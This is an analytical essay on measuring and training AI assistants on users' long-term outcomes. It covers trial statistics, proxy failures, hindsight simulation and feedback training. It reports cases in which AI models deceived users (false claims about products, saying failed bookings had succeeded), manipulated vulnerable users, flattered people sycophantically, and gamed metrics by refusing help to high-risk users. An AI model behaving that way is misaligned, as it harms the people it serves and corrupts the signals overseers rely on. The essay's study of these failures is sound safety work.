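| 5% | 4% | about 6,700 |
| 0.15% | 0.12% | about 235,000 |
| 0.015% | 0.012% | about 2.4 million |

The rate in the last row is close to the yearly suicide rate in the United States, so even a company with many millions of users would need death records and a year of follow-up to find out whether a new version prevented a fifth of suicides.

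A judge hardly reduces these numbers. By the formula from Chen and colleagues, a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would cut the 235,000 by less than 2%, because nearly all its flags are false alarms.

The rate of 0.15% is also OpenAI's weekly figure for users who show signs of possible suicidal planning. A company can count such signs in 470,000 users' transcripts without contacting anyone, but the signs are not outcomes. OpenAI cautions that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the numbers considerably. A fall from 0.15% to 0.12% could occur just because the classifier wrongly flagged three fewer users in every 10,000.

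Smaller experiments can measure behaviour before a release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India, with real stakes attached to participants' decisions. Such a study can show whether a version pushes people into worse choices, though it can't measure how often users miss rent payments.

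### Ethics and stopping rules

Releasing an update to a random group of users exposes fewer people to an unknown risk than releasing it to everyone at once, and the company learns more about that risk. Some users will still object to being part of an experiment. A random release is easier to defend if both versions have passed the same safety tests and nobody has good reason to think one is worse. It would be wrong to withhold a crisis number from half the users in distress just to measure the effect. Follow-up also needs consent, and users should be able to leave the trial without losing access to the assistant.

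The company should decide before the release what results would make it stop. If it checks the results five times and stops at the first difference that passes the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. With ten checks, it is about 19%. A standard rule from the statistician Stuart Pocock lowers the threshold to about 1.6% at each of five checks. The company can reasonably stop because of harm on weaker evidence than it would need to declare success, since an unnecessary pause usually does users little harm.

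Some failures need no statistics. If one log shows the new version encouraging a suicide, the company should withdraw it immediately and investigate.

Slow outcomes make stopping rules less useful. If the outcome is a missed rent payment within 60 days, and the company gives the new version to 235,000 people in the first week, all of them will have used it for weeks before the first complete results arrive. Starting with a few thousand users and expanding in stages is safer. The people trying to release the product should not be the ones who decide whether to stop.

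### When a better score means a worse outcome

A company that finds these trials too slow may use a proxy, such as a judge's score, but a proxy can improve while the outcome gets worse. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. It first checked that the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned 1,498 patients to encainide, flecainide or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The trial's monitors stopped that part of the study early.

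The extra beats predicted death, but they were a poor proxy for the drugs' effect because the drugs suppressed the beats and also harmed patients in some other way.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a proxy would have to do to replace the outcome in a trial. It must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the whole effect of the treatment. For a chatbot, this second condition is

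P(outcome | score, version) = P(outcome | score)

Once the score is known, knowing which version the user had should not improve a prediction of the outcome. The ratings in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues fail this condition badly. Buyers rated the two chatbots almost equally right after the chat, but far more of them regretted their choice with one chatbot than with the other.

A company can look for such failures by comparing the outcomes of users who had different versions but similar scores. This can expose a bad proxy more easily than confirm a good one. Users with the same score may differ in other ways, and a small trial may miss a real difference. A proxy that worked for the last two versions may fail for the next, just as a measure that works for one drug may fail for another.

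Training makes this more likely because it favors any change to the model that raises the score, including changes that don't improve the outcome. A drug, by contrast, doesn't change in response to how researchers measure it.

### Training on simulated consequences

Anderson and colleagues want companies to use opt-in follow-ups for evaluation first and then, "where validated", as training signals. They have in mind an optional mode for personal advice and would keep ordinary training for tasks such as coding. The most direct method, which they acknowledge is also the most expensive, would be to collect outcomes over time and train the assistant to prefer conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

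Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating what happens next. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model plays a customer who needs, say, a television with 8K resolution but can't see the product details. The customer questions the chatbot and then chooses one of three products or buys nothing. The customer learns whether the product has the feature before judging which of two such conversations gave better service. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the preferred conversation. The comparison chatbot is trained the same way, except that the customer judges before learning the result.

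They scored each choice by its usefulness. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scored 1.

With immediate judgments, the customer's satisfaction rose throughout training while usefulness fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. With judgments made after the simulated result, satisfaction and usefulness rose together, and the chatbot admitted that none of the televisions qualified. The pattern was similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. The 200 people in the later experiment also did better with the chatbot trained on judgments made after the result.

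The benefit extended beyond shopping, although both trained models were trained only on shopping conversations. On a set of tests for made-up information, where higher is better, the model trained on hindsight judgments averaged 0.50, compared with 0.43 for the model trained on immediate judgments and 0.44 for the original model.

The method works because the chatbot can't get a better result through persuasion. Convincing a customer that a television has 8K resolution doesn't change what the simulation reveals. Liang and colleagues argue that the method helps even when the simulation is inaccurate, because the simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

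That removes the reward for deception, but the advice can still be bad. The shopping simulation had a table of every product's true features, but nobody has such a table for the two savers. If the simulation assumed that everyone has emergency savings, it would consistently reward advice that suits the first saver but leaves the second without rent money. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that one simple simulated result may not capture consequences that unfold in several stages. RLHS therefore looks most promising where someone can check the result against a fact, such as whether a product has a feature or a form met a deadline.

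### Training on users' approval

Training on what users report carries a different danger. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) repeatedly trained small models on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the assistant acted as a therapist for users tempted by things like drugs or violence. Most users rewarded good advice, but 2% were gullible or overdependent and rewarded the assistant for encouraging them to give in.

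The assistant learned to distinguish susceptible users from the others by how they came across. It encouraged the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice. It also did this when the users' descriptions did not say they were gullible.

A reviewer could easily miss this behaviour. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two with susceptible users, and the average score would look fine. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. The tests didn't include the kind of user who triggered the behaviour.

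The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. In another setting, the assistant learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them.

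The users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real ratings would have this effect. It does show that a small group of users can be enough to cause it if the assistant can recognise them, and real users reveal a lot about themselves.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder case involving real users. An update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in training. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. OpenAI thinks the ratings contributed to the problem, as did other changes that weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The model was too agreeable in general, and OpenAI did not report that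 it singled out susceptible users.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to make a model give false information to others. A company that trained on follow-up surveys would likewise have to guard against users who invent outcomes.

A survey taken a month later is harder for an assistant to influence than a rating given on the spot. But an assistant that talks to someone every day could still shape their answer to "Do you regret your decision?" much more easily than it could change whether their rent was paid.

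### Delay and credit

Long-term outcomes arrive too late for the usual pace of training. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or one every two to three months. Results from a six-month follow-up survey would describe a model that the company had already replaced at least twice.

Training on a user's answer also requires estimating which replies affected it, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a user has 40 conversations in two months, each with ten replies, and then reports being less satisfied with life. That one rating is the only signal for training on 400 replies, most of which had nothing to do with the drop. If a change in one kind of reply raised life satisfaction by a hundredth of a standard deviation, a trial with equal groups would need about 157,000 users per version to detect it (2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.01²).

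One remedy that Anderson and colleagues discuss is a value model, which learns from past follow-ups to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation. The simplest way to turn its predictions into a reward for each reply is

reward for a reply = predicted outcome after the reply − predicted outcome before it

The rewards in a conversation add up to the final prediction minus the first one, so the assistant can't collect extra reward by making things worse and then better again.

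But a value model's only input is the text, so it can't distinguish the two savers any better than another reader could. A company that trains on its predictions is training on a proxy again, and the assistant may learn to produce conversations for which the model predicts good outcomes. Anderson and colleagues point out that this technique helps to spread the reward over the replies but doesn't determine what the reward should measure. The company would need to keep comparing the predictions with new outcomes, especially after each round of training.

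### Avoiding the users most at risk

An assistant can also improve its measured results by changing which people it advises. Of the 1,000 savers described earlier, the twenty with no other money accounted for about six of the seven expected missed payments. If the assistant learned to recognise these twenty and refused to discuss money with them, the rate of missed payments among the users it advised would fall from 0.7% to 0.1%. The other 980 would be no better off, and the twenty would lose a source of advice.

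This can happen without anyone intending it, because training can reinforce refusals, referrals or unhelpful replies to certain users if better figures follow. Survey results can create the same problem if unhappy users leave before the company surveys them.

A company can weaken the assistant's incentive to avoid high-risk users by counting everyone who asked for help, including the people the assistant turned away. It can also compare each user's outcome with the outcome expected for someone with the same starting risk, so that helping a person in serious trouble counts for more than helping someone who was going to be fine. This adjustment depends on how well the company has recorded each user's risks. If the assistant can detect a risk that is missing from those records, it can still score better by avoiding the people who have it.

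### Keeping outcomes as a check

A company that trains on an outcome signal can no longer rely on it as an independent test. OpenAI had this problem in 2025, when it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a model and used them again, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, in a small trial before launch. The trial looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users seemed to like it. A measure not used in training might have produced a different result.

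The argument for using outcomes in training is that the assistant will otherwise learn from some other signal. If that signal is only immediate approval, the assistant may keep pleasing people in ways that harm them, and measuring the harm every few months doesn't undo it.

A middle course is for people to learn from the outcomes and then change what they teach the assistant. If follow-ups show that savers miss fewer payments when the assistant asks about upcoming bills, the developers can train it to ask. The reward then depends on something a reviewer can see in the transcript, not on a survey answer the assistant might learn to manipulate. A new random release can show whether the change helped. This approach is slower than training on outcomes directly, and it will miss patterns that nobody thinks to look for. For suicide, delusions and other serious harms, these drawbacks seem worth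 accepting, given how poorly the safeguards worked in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

Choosing the version with the best measured rate also tends to make that rate look better than it is. Suppose a company tests ten versions that all have a true rate of 0.15%, with 235,000 users each. The lowest measured rate among them will be about 0.138% on average, purely by luck. The company should test the winner again on new users before announcing an improvement.

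Training an assistant directly on an outcome is easier to justify when the outcome is a plain fact, errors are easy to reverse and the assistant has little influence over the measurement. Whether a product had the promised feature meets all three conditions, while a user's sense of well-being meets none of them. Even when all three are met, the company should test the assistant against a different outcome from the one used in training. Holding out some users is not enough, because an assistant that has learned to coax people into positive survey answers will do the same with users whose answers were not used in training. A company that trains on survey answers could test against payment records that users have agreed to share.
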